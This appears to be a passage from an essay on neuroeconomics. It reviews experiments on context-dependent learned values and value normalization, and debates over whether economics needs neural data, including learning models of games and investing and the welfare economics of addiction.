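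Silencing particular neurons could help distinguish between the theories without settling that definition. If a circuit carries a single value for each option, disrupting it should impair choices about both amount and flavour. Gore and colleagues saw both impairments when they inhibited the orbitofrontal cortex itself. When they inhibited only its connection to the dorsomedial striatum, rats became worse at choosing the larger reward but kept their usual preferences between flavours, as expected if the brain handles the two attributes separately. The map theory predicts that silencing the orbitofrontal cortex should impair choices only when the animal has to infer something about its situation. To test this, researchers could let rats learn the current worth of foods by eating them, then immediately offer those foods in new pairs. If silencing the region still disrupted the rats' choices,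 the value theory would explain the result better.

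## Do values learned from experience behave like utilities?

In economic theory, an option's utility does not depend on what else is available. Someone offered a pear as well as an apple may choose the pear, but the apple's utility to them stays the same. Researchers can test whether learned values meet this standard without neural recordings. People learn about options in separate groups, then choose between options from different groups. If learned values behave like utilities, people should usually pick the better option, whichever group it came from.

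### Learning about options in pairs

Palminteri, Khamassi and colleagues (2015), in *Contextual modulation of value signals in reward and punishment learning*, started from a puzzle about avoiding losses. Someone who successfully avoids losing money receives nothing, so an ordinary prediction-error learner gets little reinforcement and should learn more slowly than it learns to win money. Yet people learn both equally well. Palminteri and colleagues proposed that people also learn the average value of the situation, V, and subtract it from each outcome before updating the option's value, Q:

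δ = (r − V) − Q

In their experiment, people learned to choose between two symbols in each of several fixed pairs. In a "loss" pair, one symbol lost 50 cents a quarter of the time and the other lost it three quarters of the time. The pair's average outcome is −25 cents, so losing nothing counts as +25 when outcomes are fully adjusted for that average. The better loss symbol then acquires a learned value of +12.5, even though it loses 12.5 cents per choice on average. The worse symbol in a "gain" pair acquires a value of −12.5, even though it earns 12.5 cents on average.

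When the researchers later offered the symbols in new combinations, people did choose the better loss symbol more often than the worse gain symbol, but only for pairs where they had seen both symbols' outcomes during training. The extra information made their choices less consistent with maximising utility, presumably because it taught them each pair's average more accurately.

Klein, Ullsperger and Jocham (2017), in *Learning relative values in the striatum induces violations of normative decision making*, found a similar reversal without any losses. In one pair of symbols, one paid out 60 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent. In another pair, one paid out 80 per cent of the time and the other 70 per cent. When people first chose between the 60 and 80 per cent symbols, they tended to prefer the 60 per cent one. Klein and colleagues explain this with a learning model that stores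 only the difference between the two options in a pair, which is 50 percentage points for the first pair and 10 for the second.

Hayden and Niv suggest that animals might store only which action to take. Such a learner could also struggle with new pairs of symbols, but this idea does not easily explain a preference that Klein and colleagues found. When two symbols each gave a reward 80 per cent of the time, people preferred the one that had been paired with a 20 per cent symbol to the one that had been paired with a 60 per cent symbol. How often people had chosen each symbol during training did not account for this bias.

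Brain scans in both experiments favoured relative values. In Klein and colleagues' scans, activity in the striatum rose with the outcome of the chosen symbol and fell with the outcome of the other one. It also fell as the expected difference between the two outcomes grew, as a prediction error for relative value should. Klein and colleagues found no signal suitable for updating absolute values, although a scan could easily miss one.

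### Learning at different stakes

In *Reference-point centering and range-adaptation enhance human reinforcement learning*, Bavard, Lebreton and colleagues (2018) had sixty people learn to choose between paired symbols, with either €1 or 10 cents to win or lose. The better symbol in the 10-cent gain pair earned 7.5 cents on average, and the worse symbol in the €1 gain pair earned 25 cents. In the final test, people chose the 10-cent symbol 71 per cent of the times it appeared and the €1 symbol only 41 per cent. They also preferred the 10-cent symbol when the two appeared together.

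A sufficiently concave utility curve could explain that preference, since someone who values €1 only slightly more than 10 cents should prefer the symbol that wins more often. But people also tended to prefer the better 10-cent loss symbol to the worse 10-cent gain symbol. No utility curve that rises with money can explain preferring a symbol that can only lose money over one that can only win it.

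The best model mixed relative and absolute rewards, giving each an average weight of about one half. If the relative reward is 1 for any win and the absolute reward is measured in euros, a 10-cent win counts as 0.55 and a €1 win as 1. The better 10-cent symbol then has a learned value of 0.75 × 0.55 = 0.41, while the worse €1 symbol has a value of 0.25. The absolute reward still has some influence, but not enough to rank these two symbols correctly.

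People who relied more on relative learning did better with the 10-cent pairs during training but worse in the final test. The absolute model fitted choices better early in training, and the relative model fitted them better later. In 2021, Sophie Bavard's group reported that making the learning task easier strengthened the bias, so these errors are not just a sign of poor learning.

People who correctly described how the symbols had been paired also showed more relative learning, but evidence from rats makes it less likely that the bias depends on conscious reasoning about the task. Bordeaux Neurocampus' *Humans and Rats* describes a 2026 experiment in which Lachlan Ferguson, Magdalena Soukupova and colleagues gave people and rats closely matched tasks. Both species preferred the better option from a poor pair to the worse option from a rich pair, even when the option from the rich pair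 was rewarded more often. A model that compared each outcome with the average for its context explained both species' choices best.

### Two ways to rescale a reward

Subtracting an average shifts the scale of reward, but cannot make 10 cents feel like €1. For that, the learner has to stretch or shrink the scale too. Under *range normalization*, it records where a reward lies between the worst and best in its context:

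r(normalized) = (r − r_min) / (r_max − r_min)

Suppose a poor set contains options worth 0 and 1, and a rich set contains options worth 0, 4 and 10. The option worth 1 is the best in its set, so its normalized value is 1, while the option worth 4 has a normalized value of 4/10, or 0.4. Someone who has stored these normalized values will later choose the option worth 1 over the option worth 4.

Under *divisive normalization*, the learner divides a reward by the sum of all the rewards in its context. Bavard and Palminteri (2023), in *The functional form of value normalization in human reinforcement learning*, noted that earlier experiments could rarely distinguish the two rules, because both shrink rewards in rich contexts. They therefore varied the number of options as well. Consider what each rule predicts for an option with an average payoff of 50:

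| Other options in the set | Range normalization | Divisive normalization |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.78 |
| 14 and 32 | 1 | 0.52 |
| 14 and 86 | 0.5 | 0.33 |

Across eight experiments with 500 people, adding an option did not lower the value of the best one. If anything, people later chose the best option from a set of three slightly more often than an equally good option from a pair. This is strong evidence against simple divisive normalization of learned rewards. People's ratings of each option on a scale from 0 to 100 showed the same pattern as their choices.

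The range rule was not quite right either. People still preferred options worth 86 to options worth 50 from narrower sets, although both were the best in their sets. They chose middle options much less often than the rule predicts, and nearly as rarely as the worst ones. To fit this, Bavard and Palminteri raised the normalized reward to a power that averaged about 3, which turns 0.5 into about 0.13. But when, on many trials, they displayed the best option without letting people choose it, people chose the middle option more often and came to value it much more.

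This suggests that taking an outcome changes how much weight it receives. It would also fit a rival theory in *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning*, that people give themselves an internal reward for reaching their goal. If the goal is to get the best available outcome, a middle option achieves it only when the best one is unavailable. In one data set, the range model fitted about 52 per cent of people best and the internal-reward model about 45 per cent, so neither was clearly better. The difference matters for utility because people misjudge the money under the range model, but under the internal-reward model they may value it correctly and also value succeeding.

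### Why relative values might be useful

Hunter and Daw (2021), in *Context-sensitive valuation and learning*, argue that the brain assesses utility only as a means to choosing the better option. When the brain's signals are noisy, adjusting them to the context can make choices more accurate.

Suppose a neuron can fire at 0 to 100 impulses per second. If the top of its scale is €100, its responses to 10 and 20 cents differ by only 0.1 impulses per second, which noise will easily hide. If the top is €1, they differ by 10. An animal that usually chooses between options from the same context therefore benefits from rescaling most of the time, and is worse off only when it has to compare options across contexts. Experimenters create such comparisons deliberately, so their results may exaggerate how much relative learning normally harms choices.

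### Neurons that adapt to the range

Neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex rescale much as this argument suggests. *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* reports that the slope of an offer value cell's response is inversely proportional to the range of values available, so doubling the range halves the cell's response per drop.

If the brain compared these firing rates directly, the scaling would distort choices. Suppose a monkey values one drop of juice A as much as two drops of B. Offers of A go up to 5 drops and offers of B up to 10, so the two juices have the same range of value. If each type of cell has 10 impulses per second to cover its range, one drop of A adds 2 impulses per second and one drop of B adds 1. If the experimenter then stops offering more than 5 drops of B, the B cells adapt, and one drop of B also adds 2. With direct comparison, the monkey would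 now value a drop of B as much as a drop of A.

Monkeys do not do this. Their preferences between the juices stay the same when the range changes, so a later stage in the decision must correct for the scaling. The adaptation is also only partial, according to Conen and Padoa-Schioppa (2019), in *Partial adaptation to the value range*. (The shifting utility curves that Bujold and colleagues found concerned attitudes to risk, not the rate at which a monkey trades one juice for another.)

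Monkeys thus avoid an error that people make after learning in separate contexts, possibly because monkeys compare the juices while both ranges still apply, so their brains have the information to correct for them. People who have learned about two sets of symbols need to remember the range that went with each set. If the brain stores only the normalized values, no later stage can recover the original values.

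Recordings from people suggest that the brain keeps some information about context. Shih, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Electrophysiological population dynamics reveal context dependencies during decision making*, recorded from implanted electrodes in 20 epilepsy patients while they bid for snacks. Some sites in the orbitofrontal cortex followed the value of the present snack, others followed the value of the previous one, and only a few followed both. A later stage could use a separate record of context to correct for scaling. But the patients tended to bid more after seeing a snack they valued highly. Dividing the present value by the recent one would have lowered their bids, so something else must have influenced them.

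### Divisive normalization and the third option

Other neurons adjust to the options available at that moment. *A Range-Normalization Model of Context-Dependent Choice* describes cells in the parietal cortex that represent the value of an eye movement relative to the values of all the other possible movements. In a common form of the rule, given in *The timescale and direction of influence of a third inferior alternative*, the signal for option *i* is:

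SV(i) = k·V(i) / [σ + w·(V(1) + V(2) + V(3))]

Here V is an option's original value, k sets the overall strength of the signal, w sets the influence of the context, and σ keeps the signal from depending only on the ratio of values.

Dividing every value by the same number leaves their order unchanged, so it would not affect a perfect chooser, but it would affect a noisy one because it changes the gaps between values. Suppose k is 100, σ is 10 and w is 1, and the two best options are worth 30 and 25. If the third option is worth nothing, their signals are 46.2 and 38.5, a gap of 7.7. If it is worth 20, their signals are 35.3 and 29.4, a gap of 5.9. With independent noise that has a standard deviation of 5 in each signal, the better option has the higher signal of the two 86 per cent of the time when the third option is worth nothing and 80 per cent of the time when it is worth 20.

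This violates the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, the principle that the relative preference between two options should not depend on a third. (This differs from von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom, which concerns gambles.) In 2013, Kenway Louie, Mel Khaw and Paul Glimcher reported that both monkeys and people chose less accurately between the two best options when the third was more valuable, as divisive normalization predicts.

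Later results have been inconsistent. In 2014, Bolton Chau and colleagues reported the opposite effect: a more valuable third option improved accuracy. *Value-based attentional capture affects multi-alternative decision making* repeated their paradigm in four experiments and did not replicate the improvement, finding instead that a valuable third option attracts attention and so makes choices worse. In 2020, Sebastian Gluth and colleagues also failed to find Louie's effect in two preregistered experiments. *Consistent patterns of distractor effects during decision making* argues that both effects exist and dominate in different kinds of decision. If so, an experiment could find either effect, or none, depending on its mix of decisions.

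Other effects of a third option need a different explanation. Adding a clearly worse version of one option can make that option more popular. Divisive normalization cannot favour one option like this, because it weakens every signal in the same proportion. *Irrational choices via a curvilinear representational geometry for value* reports that the worst option in a set interfered most with decisions when it was *furthest* from the best ones. The paper attributes this to the curved path that the activity of a group of neurons follows as value increases.

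If a third option does change the value of the others, the brain might still value each option separately and then normalize those values, rather than simply picking the highest. Wu and Glimcher (2018), in *The Emerging Standard Neurobiological Model of Decision Making*, divide the brain's decision network roughly this way. They place valuation in areas such as the orbitofrontal cortex and striatum, where activity for one option does not depend on the others, and comparison in a separate network. On this view, the valuation network could contain something close to utility even when choices violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Range adaptation would still affect its signals, since it depends on the offers made over a whole session and not just on the current alternative.

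### A theory of utility with a moving curve

Glimcher and the economist Agnieszka Tymula turned normalization into an economic theory in 2023. In their *expected subjective value theory*, the value of a payoff x is:

S(x) = x^a / (x^a + M^a)

M is the payoff the person has come to expect, and *a* is a fixed trait of that person. When *a* is greater than 1, the curve is S-shaped, like the monkeys' curves in the marginal-utility experiment. The person chooses the option with the highest expected value of S.

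Suppose *a* is 2 and someone expects payoffs of about £10. A sure £5 is worth 0.20 and an even chance of £10 or nothing is worth 0.25, so they gamble. If they expect only £2, the sure £5 is worth 0.86 and the gamble 0.48, so they take the sure money. The same rule produces both choices, though an economist who observed only the choices might conclude that the person's preferences were inconsistent.

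While M stays the same, S is an ordinary utility function and the person obeys the axioms of expected utility theory. Changes in M produce some of the behaviour that prospect theory explains with a reference point. A learned expectation therefore determines the shape of the utility curve. This connects reinforcement learning with utility more closely than using utility as the reward does. Glimcher and Tymula extend the theory beyond expected utility to explain violations of the independence axiom.

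Glimcher (2022) calls behaviour of this kind "efficiently irrational". Each increase in precision uses more of the brain's resources and brings a smaller benefit, so the best strategy is to accept some mistakes. Whether the divisive formula is the best way to save these resources depends on the quantities an animal encounters. *Divisive normalization is an efficient code for multivariate Pareto-distributed environments* shows that it is efficient when they follow Pareto distributions, in which small values are common and very large ones are rare. Rewards in the wild may follow this pattern, unlike those in most experiments.

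The disputes over third options weaken this theory less than they might seem to, because it divides by an expectation rather than by the sum of the options on offer. Bavard and Palminteri's results are harder for it to explain. If M is the average payoff in a context, adding a middle option to a pair should leave the best option's value about the same, as they found. But an option worth 86 in a wide set should be nearly as far ahead of an option worth 50 as it would be without any context, unless M differs between the sets and people choose using the M of the set each option came from.

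### Learning about risk from words or from experience

In most experiments supporting prospect theory, researchers told people the odds. In 2004, Ralph Hertwig, Greg Barron, Elke Weber and Ido Erev compared people who read descriptions of gambles with people who learned about the same gambles by drawing outcomes on a computer. When the choice was between 3 points for sure and an 80 per cent chance of 4, 36 per cent of those who read the descriptions chose the gamble, compared with 88 per cent of those who sampled outcomes. When the gamble was instead a 10 per cent chance of 32 points, 48 per cent chose it after reading the description and 20 per cent after sampling.

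In each case, people seemed to give the rare outcome too much weight when they read about it and too little when they sampled it, a difference called the *description–experience gap*. If a gamble had one utility, how people learned about it should not matter, as long as they had the same information.

But they often did not have the same information. People typically drew only about 15 outcomes in total. Someone who draws seven times from a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of winning has a 48 per cent chance of never seeing a win, so undervaluing that gamble is hardly irrational.

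Ordinary reinforcement learning can also produce underweighting after plenty of experience. A learner with a learning rate of 0.3 raises its estimate sharply after a win of 32 and lowers it after every failure. The estimate averages 3.2, the correct value, but it is below 3 about 63 per cent of the time because a few estimates that are much too high balance many that are slightly too low. The learner therefore usually prefers a sure 3, even though its reward is linear and it treats good and bad surprises alike.

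These explanations leave open whether people put learned and described values on the same scale. Garcia, Lebreton and colleagues tested this in 2023 by asking people to choose between a symbol they had learned about and a gamble whose odds they could see. People systematically underweighted what they had learned from experience, according to *RANGE Project*, a summary from ANR, the French research agency that funded the work. The effect appeared across nine experiments and persisted when it cost people money.

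Suppose someone has learned that one symbol wins 90 per cent of the time and another 10 per cent. If they are offered a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of winning the same prize, they should prefer the first symbol to the gamble and the gamble to the second symbol. Someone who ignored the symbols' learned values entirely would choose the gamble equally often against either symbol. People's choices leaned towards choosing the gamble equally often, even though they could tell good symbols from bad ones when choosing between symbols.

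### A broken scale or a cheap code?

Limited firing rates give the brain a good reason to rescale rewards, and we would expect an efficient code to produce the benefits at low stakes in Bavard and colleagues' experiment. Limited firing rates explain less well why someone would prefer a symbol worth 7.5 cents to one worth 25 cents. The monkeys with stable preferences between juices show that neurons can rescale without the animal losing its common scale. Someone who prefers the 7.5-cent symbol has lost part of that scale, but this may be because their brain saved effort by not storing the stakes along with the symbol.

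Compression is a weaker explanation for the neglect of learned values. It would reduce a value's influence, but people in Garcia and colleagues' experiments could use the same values well when no described gamble was present. More likely, experience and description supply different kinds of evidence, and the brain prioritizes description when both are available. This is a problem for a theory with one value signal, although people might have good reasons to trust stated odds over their own memory.

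Choices alone can also make a value signal look less stable than it is. In *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices*, Shi, Ballesta and colleagues (2022) showed two monkeys pairs of juice offers, either together or one after the other. When the offers came in sequence, the monkeys chose less accurately and favoured the second offer. The loss of accuracy was associated with weaker value signals in the orbitofrontal cortex, though the statistical evidence for this was modest. The bias towards the second offer did not appear in those signals and emerged only when the brain compared the offers. An economist relying on the choices alone would have had to describe the second juice as more valuable, even though the neural signal of its value had not changed.

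The same method could show where the bias in learned values arises. Researchers could train monkeys on a poor pair and a rich pair of pictures, then record from the same cells when the animals first chose between pictures from different pairs. If the cells responded more to the better picture from the poor pair than to a more rewarding picture from the rich pair, the error would already be present in valuation. A simpler test in people would be to remind them of the stakes before the final choice. If they then chose correctly, their brains had stored a compressed value that could still be expanded. If they still chose the 7.5-cent symbol, missing information about the stakes could not fully explain the error.

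## Does economics need evidence about neural value signals?

Neural recordings might show whether a mistaken choice arises when the brain values the options or when it compares them. Many economists would not need to know this, because they want to predict how choices respond to prices, taxes and incomes, and they can learn that by observing choices. Gul and Pesendorfer (2005) went further in *The Case for Mindless Economics*, arguing that evidence about the brain cannot bear on economic theory at all.

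### The argument for ignoring the brain

Caplin and Dean (2008), in *Economic Insights from “Neuroeconomic” Data*, reduce the essay to two claims. The first is that economic models are designed only to explain choices, so no other data can confirm or refute them. The second is that if two models predict different choices, economists can test them by observing choices, and if they predict the same choices, economists have no reason to care which is right.

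The economics website Econlib (2006) compares the first claim to saying that no study of cats could disprove a theorem about prime numbers. But it criticizes Gul and Pesendorfer for coming close to defining economics so that psychology has no bearing on it.

The economist Douglas Bernheim takes a position between theirs and that of the enthusiasts. Bernheim (2008), in *On the Potential of Neuroeconomics*, starts with the relationship that economists usually want to estimate:

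choice = f(x, ω)

Here x stands for things economists observe, such as prices and incomes, and ω for everything else, including the state of the brain. Neuroscientists split f into two steps. Conditions produce neural activity, z = Z(x, ω), and that activity helps produce the choice, Y(z, x, ω). But an economist who wants to know how a tax on sugary drinks changes purchases needs only the average effect of x on choice, which is the same whether or not anyone splits f.

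Predicting a choice from brain activity doesn't help such an economist either. Bernheim imagines a student who discovers that watching which shoppers reach for a carton of milk predicts who will buy it. The prediction is very accurate, but it doesn't show how price affects purchases. Brain activity during a decision has the same drawback, because it is part of the response that the economist is trying to explain.

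The first claim also limits what we can learn about utility from value neurons. Suppose people always choose the option that evokes the most activity in some brain region. This would not prove utility theory, because it is compatible with any pattern of choices. An apple might evoke more activity than a banana when the two appear together, a banana more than a cherry, and a cherry more than an apple. Someone who followed this activity would choose in a circle, contrary to utility theory. Conversely, someone who eliminated options with a checklist could choose consistently without any value signal.

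If the neural activity recorded for each option did not depend on the alternatives, it would be evidence about whether choices are consistent. But an experimenter who has also recorded the choices can check their consistency directly. Bernheim thinks neural evidence would add something only if it revealed a feature of the brain's wiring that guaranteed consistency in choices nobody had yet observed.

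Bernheim applies similar reasoning to the scans in which McClure and colleagues found different activity for immediate and delayed payments. A program could evaluate the two kinds of payment in separate subroutines and never reverse its earlier choices. Another could use the same code for both and reverse them constantly. So finding either separate systems or a single system in the brain would not establish whether people are consistent over time.

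### Replies from economists

Caplin and Dean accept the two claims as a test that neuroeconomic research must pass. They answer the first by building new models that make predictions about the new data, as their axioms for dopamine do. They answer the second by arguing that economists must choose among a vast number of possible models, and that evidence about how people decide can narrow the search.

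One of Caplin and Dean's examples requires no brain data. Suppose a shopper looks at jams one at a time and buys the best one seen so far. If the shopper buys plum jam one day and cherry the next, though both were on the shelf each time, the shopper may not have noticed the plum jam on the second day. Any set of choices fits this theory, so choices alone cannot test it. Caplin and Dean therefore proposed asking people to highlight their favourite option as they search, and to change it whenever they like. The experimenter records the highlighted option at a random moment and treats it as the person's choice, which gives people a reason to keep it up to date.

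A switch from cherry to plum then shows that the person prefers plum, because they must have seen both. If the same person elsewhere switches from plum to cherry, the theory fails. Such data can distinguish someone whose tastes change from someone with fixed tastes who looks at things in a different order. This difference matters for predicting how choices will change when a shop rearranges its shelves.

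Dopamine could similarly reveal what people expect. Suppose a player receives the same payoff in two rounds of a game but has a larger dopamine response in the second. If the response satisfies Caplin and Dean's axioms, the player expected less in the second round. Many economic theories depend on players' expectations in games, which economists can seldom observe directly.

*How mindless is standard economics really?* argues that standard economics already makes meaningful use of evidence other than choices, and that a theory based solely on choice has content that no choice procedure can reveal.

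Colin Camerer, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec defended brain research by comparing the mind to a firm. Economists once treated the firm as a black box that turned labour and capital into output, and later learned a great deal by studying the contracts inside it. Bernheim finds the comparison misleading because contracts inside a firm are exchanges between people, which economists study anyway, and no such exchanges take place inside a mind. He adds that economists could have spent a century using physics and engineering to refine their theories of production, but did not.

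Bernheim nevertheless sees several ways in which brain data could help with ordinary economic questions. For example, people with 401(k) plans, the retirement accounts that American employers offer, may save more because of the accounts, or because people who like saving look for jobs that offer them. If neuroscientists found a stable trait that indicated patience, economists could compare equally patient people with and without an account. This is speculative, since it requires a reliable marker and many people willing to let researchers measure it.

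Economists might also use brain activity to estimate choices they cannot observe, such as how much people would pay to prevent an oil spill. In an experiment by Bernheim, Camerer, Antonio Rangel and others, people's neural responses to items predicted their later choices, even though people did not yet know they would have to choose. But the experiment used only small sets of simple items, such as snacks. Predictions could be far less accurate for an oil spill, which is much less familiar.

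Bernheim challenges neuroeconomists to produce a new economic model, derived from brain research, that improves estimates of how an ordinary economic condition affects an ordinary economic choice. Bernheim suggests temporal-difference learning as one possible source of such a model, because it has few adjustable parameters and describes how people respond to experience.

### Is utility a firing rate?

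Paul Glimcher makes a bolder claim than any of these replies in *Foundations of Neuroeconomic Analysis* (2011), arguing that neurons encode a physical counterpart of utility, subjective value, in impulses per second. On this view, people do not merely choose as if they had utilities. The zero and unit of economic utility are arbitrary, but those of a firing rate are not. The neuron's resting rate provides a natural reference point, so a physical utility would carry more information than the one economists infer from choices.

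Fumagalli (2013), in *The Futile Search for True Utility*, rejects this. People use "utility" to mean a number that represents choices, the pleasure of an experience, or something that neurons compute. Fumagalli doubts that economists should replace the first with either of the others.

Range adaptation in the orbitofrontal cortex supports Fumagalli against the simplest version of Glimcher's claim. Offer value cells rescale their firing to the range of values on offer while a monkey's preferences between juices stay the same, so one extra impulse per second does not correspond to a fixed amount of utility. Recovering the monkey's utility requires combining the firing rate with information about the range. This leaves open the weaker claim that some physical process in the brain combines them. Dopamine responses were largest where monkeys' utility curves were steepest, which is evidence that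 utility, or something close to it, affects the brain's signals. But researchers could recognise this match only because they had already measured utility from choices.

### Learning models built from choices

Economists have used reinforcement learning for decades without consulting neuroscientists. Ido Erev and Alvin Roth (1998), in *Predicting How People Play Games*, applied it to games that, like Matching Pennies, reward random play. In their simplest model, each action has a strength. After each round, the player increases the strength of the action just taken by the difference between its payoff and the lowest possible payoff. The probability of each action is its share of the total strength. If left and right each have a strength of 10 and left earns 5 more than the lowest possible payoff, the probability of choosing left rises from 50 to 60 per cent.

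Erev and Roth tested the model on experiments that lasted at least 100 rounds. With a single adjustable parameter, it predicted people's behaviour better than game theory's equilibrium strategies did. Adding forgetting and experimentation to the model improved its predictions further.

This model contains no prediction error. A payoff of 5 adds the same strength whether or not the player expected it, and learning slows only because the total keeps growing. So the model's success supports the idea that people repeat what has paid off, but it is not evidence for the kind of learning that dopamine neurons appear to underlie.

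Colin Camerer and Teck-Hua Ho (1999), in *Experience-Weighted Attraction Learning in Normal Form Games*, combined this approach with one in which players form beliefs about their opponents. Each action has an attraction, A, and players usually choose the actions with the highest attractions. After each round they update a measure of experience, N, and then each attraction:

N(t) = ρ·N(t−1) + 1

A(t) = [φ·N(t−1)·A(t−1) + W·payoff] / N(t)

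The constants φ and ρ control how quickly players discount the past. The weight W is 1 for the action the player took and a constant *h*, between 0 and 1, for every other action. The payoff for an action not taken is what it would have earned. If *h* is 0, players learn only from what they received. If *h* is 1 and ρ equals φ, they behave as if they predicted the opponent's next move from past moves and worked out which action would earn the most.

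The prediction error reappears in one version of this rule. When ρ equals φ, N eventually settles at 1/(1 − φ), and the update for the chosen action becomes:

A(t) = A(t−1) + (1 − φ)·[payoff − A(t−1)]

This is the Rescorla–Wagner rule with a learning rate of 1 − φ. Suppose φ is 0.9 and two actions both have an attraction of 5. The player takes one and earns 10, but would have earned 14 from the other. The chosen action's attraction rises to 5.5. The other's falls to 4.5 if *h* is 0, rises to 5.2 if *h* is 0.5, and rises to 5.9 if *h* is 1. The player wants to switch only in the last case.

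Across three sets of experiments, Camerer and Ho's estimates of *h* were generally around 0.5, so people weighted payoffs they had missed about half as much as payoffs they received. Camerer and Ho found this mixture using only data on choices, more than a decade before neuroscientists devised the two-step task. This supports Gul and Pesendorfer's position, although missing a payoff in a game is different from planning through a sequence of states.

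### Investors with two ways of learning

In *Model-free and Model-based Learning as Joint Drivers of Investor Behavior* (2023), Nicholas Barberis and Lawrence Jin borrow from neuroscience to model an investor who decides what fraction of their wealth to put into the stock market. The model-based system uses past market returns to estimate future ones, then calculates the best fraction to invest. The model-free system uses Q-learning to store a value for each fraction, based on how well the investor's own portfolio has performed. The investor's decision depends on a weighted average of the two, as in the two-step task.

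The model explains why people who expect high returns hold only slightly more stock than people who expect low ones. In the model, an investor answering a survey about future returns uses only the model-based system, since the model-free system makes no forecasts of the market. But both systems affect what the investor buys, which weakens the link between beliefs and holdings.

The model also helps explain why investors' stated beliefs depend mostly on recent returns, while their holdings reflect returns from many years ago. The model-free system learns slowly, partly because it learns from each outcome mainly about the share the investor held. An old crash can therefore influence an investor's holdings long after it has stopped affecting their forecasts.

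A simplified example shows how investors who see the same market can form different habits. Suppose the market rises by 20 per cent. An investor with 80 per cent of their wealth in shares gains 16 per cent, and one with 20 per cent in shares gains 4 per cent. If the learning rate is 0.5 and all stored values start at zero, the first investor now assigns a value of 8 to holding 80 per cent in shares, and the second assigns a value of 2 to holding 20 per cent. Each prefers their current allocation to any they have not tried. This could account for the wide variation in people's holdings and their reluctance to change them.

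Barberis and Jin's model comes closer than the earlier learning models to meeting Bernheim's challenge, because it originated in brain research and concerns ordinary investment decisions. But they mostly used it to explain patterns economists had already found, and once economists have the equations, they can test them with returns, survey responses and holdings, without any brain data. Gul and Pesendorfer could accept all this. According to Noahpinion's *"The Case For Mindless Economics", 10 years on* (2015), a blog post about their essay, they do not deny that psychology and neuroscience can be useful to economists, but they object to giving such findings a larger role than inspiration.

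A good test would compare workers whose employer had randomly assigned them to pension funds with different amounts of stock. After a bad year, the model predicts that workers with more stock should be more eager to change their allocation, even if both groups expect the same returns. Reluctance to fill in forms would not produce that difference, but dislike of a large loss might. Researchers could check for this by showing both groups the same hypothetical losses.

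### Do choices show what is good for the chooser?

Economists use choices to judge policies as well as to predict behaviour. If people choose A over B, economists usually conclude that A is better for them. Stored values weaken this inference. An overtrained rat keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer wants, and a person with a strong habit may do something similar.

Addiction is the hardest case. In Bernheim and Rangel's 2004 model, addicts usually weigh costs and benefits, but a cue such as the sight of a bar can put them in a "hot" state in which they take the drug whatever they would otherwise prefer. They know this, so they may avoid bars or enter a clinic. Bernheim and Rangel based the model on evidence that dopamine helps the brain forecast reward and that addictive drugs also raise dopamine directly. The drug therefore registers as a pleasant surprise even when the person fully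 expects it, and the brain comes to forecast too much reward from it.

The neuroscientist David Redish expressed this idea as a change to the prediction error:

δ = max[ r + γ·V(next) − V(now) + D, D ]

D is the drug's direct effect, and the error can never fall below it. Suppose a drug brings a reward of 1, D is 0.5, the learning rate is 0.1 and nothing of value follows. The cue's learned value passes 1 after 11 uses, then rises by 0.05 with every further use. After 100 uses it is about 5.5, although the drug still brings a reward of only 1.

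This version is probably too strong. If cocaine always produced a positive prediction error, an animal would keep learning about new cues however well it could already predict the drug, so blocking should not occur. In 2007, Leigh Panlilio and colleagues found that, in rats, a cue that already predicted cocaine blocked learning about a second cue. Bernheim and Rangel's argument can still hold, because it requires only that the forecast is too high, not that it rises forever.

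To judge what is good for someone who makes conflicting choices, Bernheim and Rangel count A as better than B only if the person never chooses B when A is available. This rule gives no clear ranking for a recovering alcoholic who drinks with friends but at other times would commit to staying sober. Economists can then discard choices based on false information. For example, a choice someone makes after reading the details in a dark room is a poor guide to their interests. Bernheim argues that choosing to drink in response to a cue is similar, because the choice is based on a distorted forecast. Once economists discard that choice, only the commitment to stay sober remains.

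This reasoning depends on what dopamine does. If Berridge is right that dopamine makes people want a drug without making them expect more pleasure from it, the drinker may have no false belief. Economists would then need another reason to disregard the drinker's choice.

Gul and Pesendorfer's *Temptation and Self-Control* (2001) can also explain the commitment without mentioning the brain. It proposes that people care about which options are available because resisting temptation makes them worse off. Suppose someone values staying sober at 10 and drinking at 4, but resisting a drink within reach subtracts 8. At the bar, resisting would leave them with 2, so they drink and get 4. At home with no alcohol they get 10, so they would pay to stay away from the bar.

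Both theories therefore predict that the person will avoid the bar but drink once inside. They differ on whether it would help to persuade the person to resist while the drink is still within reach. In Gul and Pesendorfer's theory, successful persuasion leaves the person worse off, with 2 instead of 4. If the urge comes from a false forecast, persuasion could make the person better off. This is a problem for the claim that economists need not distinguish between models that predict the same choices, at least when economists want to give advice. Gul and Pesendorfer reply that therapy is not an aim of economics.

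Bernheim doubts that researchers could avoid the problem by measuring well-being directly in the brain. They would have to find every kind of activity that matters, separate it from whatever else the same cells do, and combine it across brain areas and over time. They can also identify the relevant activity only through its correlation with choices or reported happiness, so it cannot provide an independent standard. If someone chose A over B in every circumstance but B scored higher on a neural index, Bernheim would assume that the index had missed something.

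Zhu (2025), in *When Should Neural Data Inform Welfare?*, sets out four conditions for using neural data to judge whether a policy makes people better off:

- **Measurement validity.** The signal must encode the quantity that researchers say it does, such as a prediction error.
- **Model identifiability.** The data must be able to separate the proposed model of behaviour from its rivals.
- **Normative transparency.** Researchers must state and defend their standard of welfare.
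- **Policy relevance.** It must be possible to apply the findings fairly, lawfully and with respect for privacy.

Zhu also includes a small simulation of temporal-difference learning, in which the error moves from the reward to the cue over 300 trials, as it does in dopamine neurons. The simulation doesn't include addiction, conflict between choices or a measure of welfare, so it doesn't test any of the four conditions.

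The British Tobacco and Vapes Act 2026, which restricts tobacco sales by date of birth, is a more useful example. Zhu compares two explanations of why teenagers start smoking. Teenagers may be maximising a stable utility function that takes future addiction into account, as the economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy proposed, or cues may be distorting their choices. Both explanations can predict the same smoking, response to prices and stated wish to stop. But they imply different prediction errors, so neural data could in principle distinguish them. Zhu concludes that existing scans cannot do this, because most come from people looking at pictures of cigarettes, not deciding whether to buy them.

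Better scans would still not show which standard of welfare to use. Zhu proves that within this framework, data on choices and neurons are equally likely whichever standard the researcher adopts. A policy that makes cigarettes less tempting may be an improvement judged by a smoker's long-term interests and a loss judged by what the smoker wants now. The officials who assessed the Act used a health standard instead, valuing each additional year of life in full health at £70,000, and used no neural measurements.
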